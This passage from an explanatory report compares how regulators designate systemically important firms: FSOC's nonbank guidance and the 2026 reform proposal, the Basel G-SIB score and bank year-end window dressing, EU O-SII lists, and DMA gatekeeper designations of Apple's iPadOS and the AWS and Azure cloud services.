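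The likelihood test would constrain FSOC less than its name suggests. It would apply only when FSOC relied on the first ground in section 113, the threat from a company's distress, and not on the nature or scale of the company's activities. FSOC could use market prices, accounting models or past failures, but would not have to conclude that distress was reasonably likely. FSOC would also assume a weak economy and stress across the financial industry.

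That last assumption creates a difficulty for the cost-benefit test. Let *c* be the yearly chance of a severe crisis and *f* the chance that the company fails if one occurs. Ignoring failures at other times, the yearly chance of failure is

*p* = *c* × *f*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a crisis in a given year (*c*) is 1 in 20 and the company's chance of failing in a crisis (*f*) is 1 in 50. The chance of both in a given year (*p*) is then 1 in 1,000. The likelihood test concerns *f*, but the yearly benefit of designation depends on *p*. If FSOC used *f* in a yearly comparison with costs, it would overstate the benefit by a factor of 20. It therefore also needs to estimate *c*, and any estimate would be rough because severe crises are rare.

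### "Severe damage" and "substantially impair"

Section 113 does not define a threat to US financial stability. FSOC set the standard at "significant damage" to the broader economy in 2012 and raised it to "severe damage" in 2019. In 2023 it rejected the 2019 wording as too restrictive for a body that is supposed to respond to emerging threats, and defined a threat as anything that could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy.

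The 2023 wording is easier to meet in two ways. "Substantially" is weaker than "severe", and FSOC no longer has to show the resulting damage to the economy. If a company's failure would stop several large banks from lending for a month, FSOC could argue that this would substantially impair the financial system's support for the economy. Under the 2019 wording, it would also have to show that the lost lending would severely damage the economy. Collyer had found FSOC's case against MetLife weak on this link between financial losses and economic harm.

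FSOC's 2026 proposal would bring back the "severe damage" standard for designations, which require a "threat" to financial stability. It would use a lower standard, "significant damage", to define a "risk" to financial stability, the concept that guides FSOC's work on activities. FSOC reasons that Congress must have meant different things by "threat" and "risk" because it used them in different sections of the Act. A danger could therefore be serious enough for FSOC to press other regulators to act but not serious enough for a designation, even if those regulators did nothing. FSOC does not say how much damage counts as severe, and it asked the public to suggest criteria.

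In 2023 FSOC put its definition in a separate Analytic Framework, which its commitment to public comment does not cover. The proposal would move the definition back into the guidance, so a later council would have to invite comments before adopting one that is easier to meet.

Under the proposal, FSOC would also treat obstacles to economic growth as a source of financial instability, and would consider whether financial regulation imposes "undue burdens" that hold growth back. It would count harm to growth among the costs of a designation.

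### How a company can avoid designation

In 2019 FSOC promised companies an "off-ramp" before designation. It would tell a company early in a review which risks it had found, so the company could reduce them. FSOC kept the early warning in 2023 but set limits on it. It did not expect to advise companies on what to change, to slow a review while a company considered changes, or to hold back because of changes a company had proposed but not completed.

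The 2026 proposal would reverse much of that. After a preliminary review, FSOC intends to identify steps the company or its regulators could take, and generally expects them to deal with material risks within 180 days. They could take longer if the fix required a formal procedure, such as a new rule. At present a company must get at least 60 days' notice before FSOC votes on whether to start an in-depth review, so the new step could add months. FSOC admits that costs could rise if the company fixes only part of the problem or the regulators are slow.

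A company that follows such a list may be reducing the danger it poses rather than engaging in threshold avoidance. GE Capital shed more than half its assets to end its designation, and a smaller company with less short-term debt is less dangerous. But a company could make the changes and then gradually reverse them once the review ends. FSOC could open a new review, but it would have to start again from the preliminary stage.

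Companies also no longer have a numerical threshold to stay under. In 2019 FSOC abolished the Stage 1 screen, with its $50 billion asset figure, because it had caused confusion and did not fit the activities-based approach. In 2023 some commenters asked for uniform thresholds again, but FSOC refused, saying that nonbank companies differ too much for one set of thresholds and that their businesses change fast enough to make any thresholds obsolete. A lender therefore can't count on avoiding review by keeping its assets under $50 billion, but it also has less idea how likely a review is.

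Under FSOC's 2019 guidance and its 2026 proposal, if a designated company transfers most of its assets or liabilities to another nonbank financial company, the designation passes to the buyer, so a company could not escape designation by moving its business into a new firm.

### The proposal and the bill in 2026

FSOC voted unanimously on 25 March 2026 to publish the proposal. The law firm Debevoise's note *Back to the Future* (2026) concludes that the proposal would "lengthen and narrow" the path to designation. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) describes it as largely a return to the 2019 version. Comments closed on 14 May, the date on letters from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and a Joint Trades Coalition (2026).

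Treasury staff presented the comments to FSOC in July, when it was still working on a final text, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026). Treasury's account of FSOC's 29 September meeting, republished as *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), covers household finances, bank supervision and the budget but does not mention the guidance. The 2023 version stays in force until FSOC adopts a replacement.

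Congress may make part of the change permanent. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Financial Stability Oversight Council Improvement Act of 2025* (2026) would add a step to section 113 itself. Before voting on a proposed designation, FSOC would have to consult the company and its main regulator and find each alternative impracticable or insufficient to mitigate the threat. The alternatives include other action by FSOC, action by the regulator, and a written plan from the company.

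The company's written plan is the most important of these. In 2023 FSOC refused to hold back a designation on the basis of changes that a company had promised but not made. The bill would bar FSOC from proposing a designation until it had explained why such a promise was not enough, and a designated company could challenge that finding in court. FSOC could waive this step in an emergency. The bill does not change the anti-evasion clause in section 113(c), and it does not mention cost-benefit analysis, likelihood or severe damage, so later councils could still change their approach to the last three.

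The bill has support from both parties. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *FSOC Improvement Act* (2026), a letter urging members to vote for the bill, records a committee vote of 47 to 4. Real Estate Roundtable's *House Passes Bipartisan FSOC Reform Bill* (2026) reports that the House passed it by voice vote on 9 February 2026. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee two days later, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* still listed it there in early August. It will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

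### What the auditors found

The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight set out to judge whether the 2023 guidance let FSOC respond effectively to threats. Its audit covered December 2019 to July 2024, but the guidance took effect in January 2024 and so applied for only about the last six months. In its July 2026 report, the council declined to answer its main question because FSOC had since proposed to change the guidance.

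The auditors did raise a "matter of concern" about the designations committee's failure to meet. FSOC cited the lack of candidates and pointed out that two other committees, which met regularly, were watching for threats. The auditors accepted this. They found no problem with FSOC's efforts to carry out its duties under section 113, and suggested changing the committee's charter to require meetings only when a company is under in-depth review.

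That finding deserves limited weight. It rests partly on a questionnaire that the auditors sent to FSOC's member agencies, which were in effect assessing their own work. FSOC's explanation that it had no candidates is also somewhat circular, because the lack of candidates may have resulted partly from the committee's inactivity. The committee's job includes helping FSOC consider companies for designation, and under the 2023 guidance senior officials can ask it for an initial analysis before any formal review begins.

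Strict guidance cannot fully explain why FSOC stopped using the power, either. The looser 2023 version was in force for a year before the administration changed in January 2025, and FSOC designated nobody in that time. In March 2026, American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* reported that more than a decade had passed since the last designation. Guidance can make a designation easier or harder to defend, but seven members, including the Treasury Secretary, must still vote for it.

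## Supervisory judgement in the scoring of systemically important banks

FSOC votes on each company separately, without a formula. Supervisors of the world's largest banks start from a published score, which they follow in nearly every case and may override only in exceptional ones. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors from the main financial centres, designed the score. Each November the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, publishes a list of G-SIBs based on it. National authorities then require the listed banks to hold extra capital.

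The Basel Committee's rules for scoring banks are in *Global systemically important banks*, a chapter of its standards. The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do to the world economy, but not how likely the failure is. Collyer read FSOC's 2012 guidance as including that likelihood.

### How the score works

The Committee scores a sample made up of the 75 largest banks, the previous year's G-SIBs and any others that national supervisors add by judgement. Each bank reports 13 indicators, which the Committee groups into five categories with equal weight:

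- **Size:** total exposures, which means loans, securities and other commitments.
- **Cross-border activity:** claims and liabilities outside the home country.
- **Interconnectedness:** lending to other financial firms, borrowing from them, and securities the bank has issued.
- **Substitutability:** custody of clients' assets, payments, underwriting and trading volume, all services that customers might struggle to replace.
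- **Complexity:** derivatives traded outside exchanges, securities held for trading or sale, and "Level 3" assets, which banks must value largely by their own estimates because they have no usable market price.

A bank's score on an indicator is its share of the sample's total, in basis points (hundredths of a percent):

indicator score = 10,000 × (bank's amount ÷ total for all banks in the sample).

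A bank with 3% of the total for an indicator therefore scores 300 on it. The Committee averages the indicators within each category, giving two of the four substitutability indicators half the weight of the other two. It then averages the five categories and rounds to the nearest whole point. It caps the substitutability category at 500 because that category had more influence than intended on the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting or custody.

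The Basel Committee publishes the scoring scale and the data behind the scores on its web page *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*. A bank that scores 130 or more is a G-SIB. The Committee sorts G-SIBs into "buckets" 100 points wide, each with its own capital surcharge.

| Bucket | Score | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% |
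| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% |

Risk-weighted assets count a bank's assets according to their riskiness, so a safe government bond counts for less than a business loan.

Because the score is a share, the cut-off rises automatically in absolute terms as banking grows. The sample's total exposures rose from €66 trillion at the end of 2013 to €112 trillion at the end of 2024, partly because the Committee began to count banks' insurance subsidiaries. A bank with steady exposures of €1 trillion would have scored 151 on size in 2013 and 89 in 2024. But if every large bank doubled its derivatives, no bank's score would change, even though a failure could do more damage.

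### A bank at 133

Suppose a bank scores 180 for size, 140 for cross-border activity, 130 for interconnectedness, 90 for substitutability and 125 for complexity. The average is 133, which puts the bank in bucket 1. If the bank cuts its complexity score to 105 before the end of December, the average falls to 129 and it is no longer a G-SIB by score.

The cut-off is a notch, meaning that a small change in a bank's score can cause a large change in its obligations. If the bank has €400 billion of risk-weighted assets, leaving bucket 1 removes a capital requirement of €4 billion. If each euro of equity costs the bank five cents a year more than the debt it would replace, that saves €200 million a year. The bank also avoids other duties that the FSB (2025) lists for G-SIBs, including yearly reviews of how authorities would wind it up and a minimum amount of debt that can absorb losses if it fails.

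The bank could lose those four points in several ways. The table below uses the published totals for end-2024 to show how large a cut each would require, ignoring the tiny effect of the bank's own cut on the total.

| Indicator | Weight in the score | Total for the sample | Cut that lowers the score by one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total exposures | 20% | €112,282 billion | €56 billion |
| Cross-border claims | 10% | €26,525 billion | €27 billion |
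| Borrowing from financial firms | 6.67% | €11,117 billion | €17 billion |
| Securities for trading or sale | 6.67% | €4,445 billion | €6.7 billion |
| Level 3 assets | 6.67% | €756 billion | €1.1 billion |
| Derivatives outside exchanges (notional) | 6.67% | €715,872 billion | €1,074 billion |

A bank would find it hard to lower its score by shrinking as a whole, because a single point requires €56 billion less in exposures. Level 3 assets seem to require the smallest reduction per point, but they are difficult to sell quickly at a fair price. Derivatives are easier to reduce than their notional value suggests. The indicator counts this value, which is the sum on which the parties calculate payments and is far larger than what either side stands to lose. A bank with a score of 125 on that indicator has contracts with a notional value of almost €9 trillion, and it can cancel pairs that offset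 each other without changing its risk much.

If the example bank scored 125 on all three complexity indicators, it would need to cut each by 16%, or about €1.4 trillion of derivatives by notional value, €1.5 billion of Level 3 assets and €9 billion of securities. The bank could add much of this back in January.

### Evidence of year-end window dressing

Bankers and regulators call this temporary adjustment window dressing. Banks can do it because most indicators measure their position on one day, usually 31 December. Payments, underwriting and trading volume are totals for the year, so reducing activity in the last week barely changes them.

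Banks also shrink at year-end for reasons other than lowering their scores. Clients trade less over the holidays, and some national levies depend on year-end balance sheets. A better test than comparing December with September is whether banks with more to gain from a lower score shrink more than others do.

Behn, Mangiante, Parisi and Wedow applied that test in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (2019), a European Central Bank working paper, and found that systemically important banks reduced a range of activities at year-end. The reductions were larger at banks with a stronger incentive to lower their scores and at banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust. Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik also found, in *Is Window Dressing by Banks Systemically Important?* (2021), that EU banks in the G-SIB framework compressed their balance sheets at year-end.

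FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’* reports that the Committee, in its own research, attributed around half of the year-end contractions it observed to window dressing by G-SIBs. The adjustments were sizeable and particularly marked in derivatives, as one would expect from the arithmetic above.

The derivatives trade body ISDA and two other financial associations dispute this. Their *Joint Response to BCBS G-SIB Window Dressing Consultation* (2024) objected that the Committee's concern was "not founded on robust evidence". The associations have an interest in the outcome, but the objection has some merit. No one observes why a bank cancelled a contract in December, so the estimate of one half depends on how well the comparison banks show what G-SIBs would have done anyway. The finding that banks with more at stake shrink more is harder to attribute to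 holidays, which affect all of them.

Window dressing also harms banks that don't do it. Suppose a bank would score 120 if no bank adjusted its figures, but every other bank in the sample cuts its year-end figures by 10%. The sample total falls by almost 10%, so the first bank's share rises, its score becomes 133, and it enters the tier without having grown.

### The move to close the year-end gap

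In March 2024 the Basel Committee opened a consultation on window dressing, with comments due by 7 June. It proposed that banks report most indicators as averages over the year instead of year-end values. Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets* gave 1 January 2027 as the earliest date for any change. The Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments on 16 October 2026 and opened a separate consultation on the wider scoring method the same day. The November 2026 list of systemically important banks still used year-end data.

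A temporary dip lowers a bank's average less when the bank must take the measurement more often. With four quarter-end figures, the bank at 133 could not escape designation by dipping to 129 in December, because its average would be 132. To bring the rounded average down to 129, it would need a December score below 119, which means cutting complexity from 125 to below 55. It could also make the smaller cut at every quarter-end and reverse it afterwards. With daily figures, a two-week dip of four points would lower the average by only about 0.15 points.

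The Committee saw benefits in requiring every bank in the exercise to report averages, but also asked about limiting the requirement to a narrower group to reduce the reporting burden. If only existing G-SIBs had to report averages, a bank just below the cut-off could keep lowering its December figures, and it has the most to gain from doing so.

Another proposal would require fewer banks to publish their indicators. Banks outside the main sample must currently do so if their exposures exceed €200 billion. Walker calculated in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting* (October 2026) that raising the threshold to €350 billion would reduce this group by 60%. Most of these banks are far below the cut-off for designation, but outsiders would have fewer figures to help them notice one that was growing quickly.

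### When supervisors may override the score

Supervisors can add a bank even if its score is 129 all year, since the Basel Committee expressly allows them to put banks with scores below the cut-off on the list. Four principles limit this power:

- Supervisors should override the score only in exceptional cases, which the Committee expects to be rare.
- They should consider the effect of the bank's failure on the global system, and not its probability.
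- Their opinion of a country's regulation, or of its arrangements for winding up failed banks, should play no part.
- They need well-documented evidence that others can verify, both in figures and in words.

The evidence may include indicators that banks already report but that are not used in the score, and facts that are hard to quantify, such as a major restructuring.

A decision to override goes through five steps:

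1. Supervisors collect data and comments on every bank in the sample.
2. The Committee calculates the scores and buckets mechanically.
3. The relevant authorities, mainly the bank's home supervisor and the supervisors of countries where it operates, propose adjustments.
4. The Committee makes recommendations to the FSB.
5. The FSB and national authorities make the final decisions, in consultation with the Committee.

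An authority may challenge a bank's score only if changing it would materially affect how regulators treat the bank, for example by moving it to a different bucket. An authority other than the home supervisor must consider the views of the home supervisor and the main host supervisors. None of the five steps includes a hearing for the bank, whereas section 113 gives a company one before FSOC's final vote. A bank that objects must rely on any rights it has under national law against the national authority that imposes the charge.

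The evidence needed depends on who proposes the change and in which direction.

| Who proposes | A lower charge | A higher charge |
|---|---|---|
| Home supervisor | Stronger justification | Ordinary standard |
| Another authority | Ordinary standard | Stronger proof and documentation |

A home supervisor that wants a lower charge must meet a stricter standard because it might favour a national bank. A lower charge helps that bank compete abroad, while other countries would bear part of the damage if it failed. A foreign authority that wants a higher charge must also meet a stricter standard, because it could use the charge to burden a rival of its own banks or to gain extra protection for its own economy at another country's expense.

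The Committee explains this by saying that it sets minimum standards. That fits the first half well, because a home supervisor that asks for more than the minimum does not undermine the standard. It also helps to explain the second half, since a country that must apply a minimum has not agreed to let other countries raise that minimum for one of its banks.

However, these rules apply only once somebody makes a proposal. The home supervisor does not have to propose adding a bank that scores 129, and if it does not, a foreign authority that wants the bank added has to meet the stricter standard, probably with less information. A home supervisor can therefore protect its bank more easily by doing nothing than by asking for a lower charge.

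The rule that overrides must be exceptional also limits their use against window dressing. If one bank's score dropped from 133 to 129 every December, its supervisor could document the pattern with quarterly data and argue that the year-end score understated the damage the bank's failure would do. This argument would satisfy the principle that judgement should concern impact. But if a large share of the sample did the same, correcting each score by judgement would no longer be exceptional, so the Committee needed to change how scores were measured.

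### How often supervisors have used this power

Home supervisors used their judgement to add banks to the first G-SIB list, which the FSB published in November 2011. They added none this way to the two most recent lists, which contained no new banks. The FSB named the same 29 banks in 2025 as in 2024. Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026) reports that the next list came out on 25 November 2026, and 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026) reports that it contained the same 29. Supervisors could still have used their judgement in both years to keep a bank on the list or to choose its bucket.

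Only two banks changed buckets in 2026. BNP Paribas moved up from bucket 2 to bucket 3, and the Japanese group MUFG moved down from bucket 2 to bucket 1. The FSB attributed the changes mainly to the banks' business, with complexity having the largest effect on scores, as in 2025. Bucket 5 is empty, JPMorgan Chase is alone in bucket 4, five banks are in bucket 3, seven are in bucket 2 and 16 are in bucket 1.

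Outsiders can partly check whether supervisors used judgement. The Basel Committee publishes each bank's indicators and the sample totals, so anyone can recalculate a score and compare it with the bank's bucket. If a listed bank scores 125, which is below the threshold for listing, supervisors must have used judgement to include it. The check is less reliable for a bank within a point or two of a boundary, because banks sometimes correct their figures after publishing them. It also cannot reveal proposals to use judgement that the other authorities rejected.

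The timing of the surcharge gives a bank another chance to avoid an increase. A higher charge takes effect in January, fourteen months after the list is published, while a lower one applies immediately unless the national authority delays it. A bank that moves up on the November 2026 list, which uses data from the end of 2025, would face its higher charge from January 2028. The November 2027 list will come out before then, using newer data. If the bank's score has fallen back on that list, it may never have to meet the higher charge.

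### The Banking Union adjustment

The clearest recent use of judgement in the G-SIB framework lowers banks' capital surcharges. The European Banking Union gives the euro area, and any other EU country that joins, a common system for supervising large banks and dealing with their failure. Under the ordinary score, a French bank's loan to an Italian company still counts as cross-border activity. European authorities argued that a border inside the banking union complicates a bank's failure less than a border between, say, France and Japan.

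In May 2022 the Basel Committee agreed to calculate a parallel score for G-SIBs based in the Banking Union. The parallel score is the bank's ordinary score minus 66% of the amount by which it would fall if exposures within the union counted as domestic. Suppose a bank's ordinary score is 340 and would be 310 with those exposures counted as domestic. The reduction is 30 points, and 66% of it is 19.8, so the parallel score is 320. The bank moves from bucket 3 to bucket 2, and its surcharge drops from 2% to 1.5%.

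The adjustment cannot remove a bank from the list, so a bank with an ordinary score of 135 and a parallel score of 128 stays in bucket 1. The adjustment also does not change the scores of banks outside the union, such as those in London or New York.

It is odd to call this adjustment judgement, since a fixed percentage applied every year to a whole class of banks is a rule and hardly an exceptional response to one bank's circumstances. The adjustment also comes close to breaching the principle that opinions of a country's arrangements for failed banks should play no part, because the case for it depends on the union's common arrangements. However, the Committee had reserved the Banking Union for a separate review, and the principle concerns which banks are G-SIBs, which the adjustment does not affect. One can also reasonably argue that the adjustment corrects the measurement of cross-border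 activity rather than rewarding good regulation.

The 66% is harder to defend as a measurement. A full reduction would be right if borders inside the union no longer mattered, and no reduction would be right if they mattered as much as any others. Two-thirds looks like a compromise between supervisors who disagreed about how complete the union was. But the figure is public and the same for every bank, so a supervisor cannot use it to favour one bank over another in the same position.

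The EU's Capital Requirements Directive also lets a national authority use its judgement to move a G-SIB to a higher bucket, or to designate a bank whose score is below the cut-off.

### The EU's national lists

The EU uses judgement more freely for banks that matter to one country, which its law calls "other systemically important institutions" (O-SIIs). A bank that holds a third of a small country's deposits may be negligible globally, but its failure could leave many households and businesses unable to make payments or get credit.

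The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes common rules for bank supervisors, set out the method in its 2014 guidelines. Each bank's score combines ten indicators in four equally weighted categories: size, importance to the economy, complexity together with cross-border activity, and interconnectedness. The score is again in basis points, but normally measures the bank's share of the national banking system. A bank above 350 points, or 3.5% of that system, automatically becomes an O-SII. A national authority may raise this cut-off to 425 or lower it to 275 to suit the structure of its banking sector.

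The authority can then use its judgement to add banks that score below the cut-off. It may weight the ten standard indicators differently, or choose from a list of optional ones, such as a bank's role in clearing and settlement. It must publish an outline of its method and explain why the optional indicators matter in its country. The main numerical limit is that it should not designate a bank with a score of 4.5 points or less.

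That limit is very low. In a national banking system with €500 billion in assets, a bank with 4.5 points on every indicator would have only €225 million in assets, compared with €17.5 billion for a bank at the normal cut-off of 350 points. The guidelines therefore allow the authority to designate nearly any bank of consequence, and the main constraint is its duty to give reasons. The guidelines treat judgement as a normal second stage after the score, whereas the Basel rules reserve it for exceptional cases.

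Designation as an O-SII also has less fixed consequences. A new G-SIB must hold extra capital worth at least 1% of its risk-weighted assets, but a national authority decides how large an O-SII's buffer should be. It may set the buffer anywhere from zero to 3% of risk-weighted assets without the European Commission's permission. An authority can therefore designate a borderline bank without sharply raising its capital requirement. A designated bank with no buffer still counts as a "large institution" under EU law and has to disclose more about its finances.

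This freedom means that a bank with 300 points is automatically an O-SII in a country with a cut-off of 275, but in a country with a cut-off of 350 or 425 it becomes one only if the authority adds it by judgement. Counting the banks added by judgement can therefore mislead, because an authority that lowers its cut-off will add fewer banks that way and may still end up with a longer list.

Buffers vary too, even for banks with similar scores. In December 2020 the EBA called for a common EU method for minimum O-SII buffers, to stop authorities from setting them too low for their own banks. The Basel rule on home supervisors that seek lower charges addresses the same concern, but other countries have less opportunity to object to O-SII buffers, because each authority scores its own banking system.

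The two lists can also cover the same bank. BNP Paribas (2026) reported an O-SII buffer of 1.75% from January 2027 and 2% from January 2028, when its G-SIB surcharge will also reach 2%. Only the higher of the two applies. If the bank returned to bucket 2 in November 2027, its G-SIB surcharge would be 1.5%, but the 2% O-SII buffer would still apply. A lower G-SIB score would therefore not reduce this requirement, though it would lower the bank's leverage ratio requirement, a separate minimum that compares capital with total exposures regardless of risk. BNP Paribas expects that minimum to rise from 3.85% to 4.10% in January 2028 if it stays in bucket 3 and its supervisor's other demands do not change.

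## EU designation of digital platforms that miss the size tests

The EU also combines size tests with judgement for digital platforms. Its Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022 places extra duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose services other businesses depend on to reach customers. The duties apply to particular services, so a company can be a gatekeeper for its app store but not for its cloud business. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, puts the maximum fine for a breach at 10% of worldwide annual turnover.

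### Two routes to gatekeeper status

A company must meet three requirements in Article 3(1) of the DMA to be designated a gatekeeper. Under Article 3(2), a company that reaches certain numerical thresholds is presumed to meet all three. *Cases DMA.100013 Apple* (2023), the European Commission decision that first designated Apple a gatekeeper, sets out this presumption.

| Requirement | Numbers behind the presumption |
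|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU's internal market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, with the same service in at least three member states |
| A service that is an important gateway for business users to reach end users | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
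| An entrenched and durable position, now or in the near future | Both user numbers in each of the last three financial years |

The DMA covers ten kinds of service, such as search engines, operating systems and cloud computing. A company that meets all the size tests for one of them must notify the Commission within two months, and the Commission then has 45 working days to designate it. The company can try to rebut the presumption that it is a gatekeeper, but its arguments must relate directly to the size tests. The Commission disregards economic arguments about how to define the market or how efficient the service is.

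If a company misses at least one size threshold but still meets the three requirements, Article 3(8) requires the Commission to designate it after a market investigation under Article 17. The Commission chooses whether to open an investigation, so in practice it has much the same freedom to leave a company alone as FSOC, which may designate a company under section 113 but does not have to.

In the investigation, the Commission may consider some or all of seven factors. The European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 29 kwietnia 2024 r* (2024), the Polish text of an official summary of a later Apple decision, lists them:

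- the company's size, including its turnover and market value
- how many business users and end users the service has
- network effects (a service becomes more useful as more people join it) and advantages from access to data
- economies of scale and scope
- lock-in, including the cost of switching and habits that discourage it
- a conglomerate structure, or ownership of several stages of the same business
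- other structural features of the business or service.

The factors have no weights or cut-offs, so a company just below the user thresholds can't calculate whether it qualifies for designation. They also let the Commission consider a much wider range of evidence than a company may use to rebut the presumption.

According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Commission "shall endeavour to conclude" the investigation within 12 months, so this is a target, not a binding deadline. The company can inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing to its preliminary findings. Once designated, the company has six months to comply.

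### The ban on splitting services

Suppose an online marketplace with 60 million monthly users in the EU splits into a German site and a French site with 30 million each. Both sites' users would still be counted together, whatever the motive for the split, because an annex to the DMA bars a company from treating services as distinct mainly on the basis of their web addresses or geography.

A split into a clothes marketplace and a furniture marketplace would be harder to deal with. The annex treats services as distinct if people use them for different purposes, so the company could argue that it has two services, each with fewer than 45 million users. Article 13 bans companies from splitting a service, by any means, to get around the thresholds. If the Commission can show that this was the aim, it can still designate the company by the ordinary route, in 45 working days.

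If the Commission can't show the aim, it can open an investigation under Article 3(8), which doesn't require a finding about motive. If it did so and proved that one of the halves was an important gateway on its own, the company would have delayed designation by some months at most.

A company that already offers several similar products can argue that each should be measured against the size thresholds separately. Apple argued in 2023 that it ran five app stores, one for each type of device, and that only the iPhone store met the thresholds. The Commission designated the App Store as a single service.

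### iPadOS, the first use of the power

Apple's tablet software, iPadOS, was the first service the Commission designated without relying on the presumption, as LexBlog's *When the Rubber Hits the Digital Road* (2025) notes. In July 2023 the Commission had proposed to list iPadOS in its ordinary designation, alongside the iPhone's iOS. By its final decision on 5 September, it had concluded that iPadOS was a separate service and so had to meet the user thresholds by itself.

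Apple's iPadOS missed the threshold for end users. The European Commission's *Case DMA.100047* (2023), which opened an investigation into iPadOS, records that Apple reported fewer than the required 45 million monthly end users in the EU for 2021. The public version leaves out the exact figure. iPadOS therefore also failed the test that requires a platform to exceed both user thresholds for three years. Apple easily met the financial tests, and iPadOS had more than enough business users.

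According to the Commission's press release, republished by IEU Monitoring (2024), iPadOS had eleven times the threshold number of business users, which implies roughly 110,000, and close to 45 million end users, a number likely to increase. The Commission also found that businesses valued iPadOS as a way to reach customers who were unusually willing to pay. A developer who left would lose those customers. LexBlog quotes the decision's finding that launching a rival operating system "entails very high development and other upfront costs".

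The Commission cited Apple's wider range of devices as a reason end users are locked in to iPadOS. Someone whose passwords, photos and messages move automatically between an iPhone and an iPad would lose that convenience with another maker's tablet. This is plausible, but the official summary gives no figure for how often people switch or what it costs them. The evidence that iPadOS's position is durable is firmer, since it had been one of the two leading tablet systems in the EU for more than ten years.

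Even with the forecast growth, the Commission would have had to wait years to rely on the presumption, which requires three years above the user numbers. If iPadOS had first passed 45 million users in 2024, the presumption would have applied only in early 2027.

The Commission sent Apple its preliminary findings on 13 December 2023, and Apple replied on 17 January 2024. The Commission designated iPadOS on 29 April, less than eight months after opening the case. Apple said it would engage constructively, according to Silicon Republic's *Apple’s iPadOS labelled as gatekeeper under EU’s DMA* (2024). Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, said the Commission would investigate other services below the thresholds if they looked like gateways, as RTTNews' *EU Designates Apple's IPadOS As Gatekeeper* (2024) reports.

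Apple had until 29 October 2024 to make iPadOS comply. According to the European Commission's *Apple’s operating system iPadOS must comply with all relevant obligations* (2024), Apple's new duties included letting users choose their default browser, allowing other companies' app stores, and giving accessories such as headphones and smart pens effective access to iPadOS features. Apple published its compliance measures in early November, and the Commission said it would assess them.

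### Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services

On 18 November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, which rent out computing power, storage and software over the internet. Its *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025) acknowledged that neither met the thresholds.

The user thresholds suit services that people log into themselves, such as social networks. Cloud providers mostly sell to organisations through enterprise contracts, which makes individual users hard to count, as Kirkwood explains. Suppose a hotel chain rents servers from AWS, 200 of its staff manage them, and two million guests book rooms through an app that runs on them. Amazon could count one customer, the 200 staff who knowingly use AWS, or the two million guests who depend on it without knowing. None of these figures measures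 how hard it would be for the hotel chain to switch to another provider.

According to figures Kirkwood cites, AWS has about 28% of the world cloud market, Azure 21% and Google Cloud 14%. In June 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that AWS and Azure both had vast user bases, high switching costs and far more capacity and investment than their competitors (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). It also found that AI tools had become decisive in customers' choice of provider, and that AWS and Azure kept much of the resulting demand.

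The Commission designated Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services on 8 December 2026, about three weeks after its 12-month target. The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* describes them as the EU's two largest providers, with a leading position of nearly two decades and proprietary features that make it difficult for businesses to switch. It calls them gateways because many businesses need them to run digital services for consumers.

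Amazon argues in *Why applying the DMA to cloud would regulate away EU competitiveness* that AWS, its cloud business, is not a "gateway" because it supplies technical building blocks, has no contact with its customers' customers, and doesn't decide which businesses can reach which consumers. Many clients also use AWS only for internal work such as accounting. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes a similar objection in *EU's Cloud "Gatekeeper" Designation Is Another Overreach Under the DMA* (2026) and recommends ordinary EU competition law instead.

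Article 3(8) of the Digital Markets Act lets the Commission designate services that miss the size thresholds, but the Commission must still prove that a cloud service is an important gateway. Amazon is right that a cloud provider doesn't introduce buyers to sellers as an app store does. If a service is a gateway merely because businesses can't serve consumers without it, an electricity supplier would be one too. This is a better objection than the complaint in NetChoice's *When the Rules Don't Fit, Europe Rewrites Them* that the Commission had to "step around its own rules", since Article 3(8) is one of those rules.

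The Commission's best answer is that lawmakers put cloud computing, but not electricity, on the DMA's list of services. They must have expected that some cloud service could qualify, which would be hard to reconcile with a test that only services that match buyers with sellers could meet. That doesn't prove that AWS qualifies. *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU's Big Tech gatekeeper rules* (Foo, 2026) reports that Amazon will take the decision to court, where the reading of "gateway" is likely to be central.

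As evidence of competition, Amazon also cites a Deloitte finding that more than 70% of European customers use several cloud providers, and the UK competition authority's decision not to designate AWS under a similar law. The Deloitte figure is weak evidence about lock-in, because a company may keep its website with one provider and its archive with another and still find both difficult to move. The UK decision is stronger evidence, although the authority applied a different statute.

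Microsoft objected mainly that the Commission had left out Google Cloud. It argued that Google was growing faster and that designating only Google's two larger rivals could distort competition, according to *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026). The Open Markets Institute's *Levelling the playing field for cloud services* supports both designations and also calls for the Commission to investigate Google Cloud.

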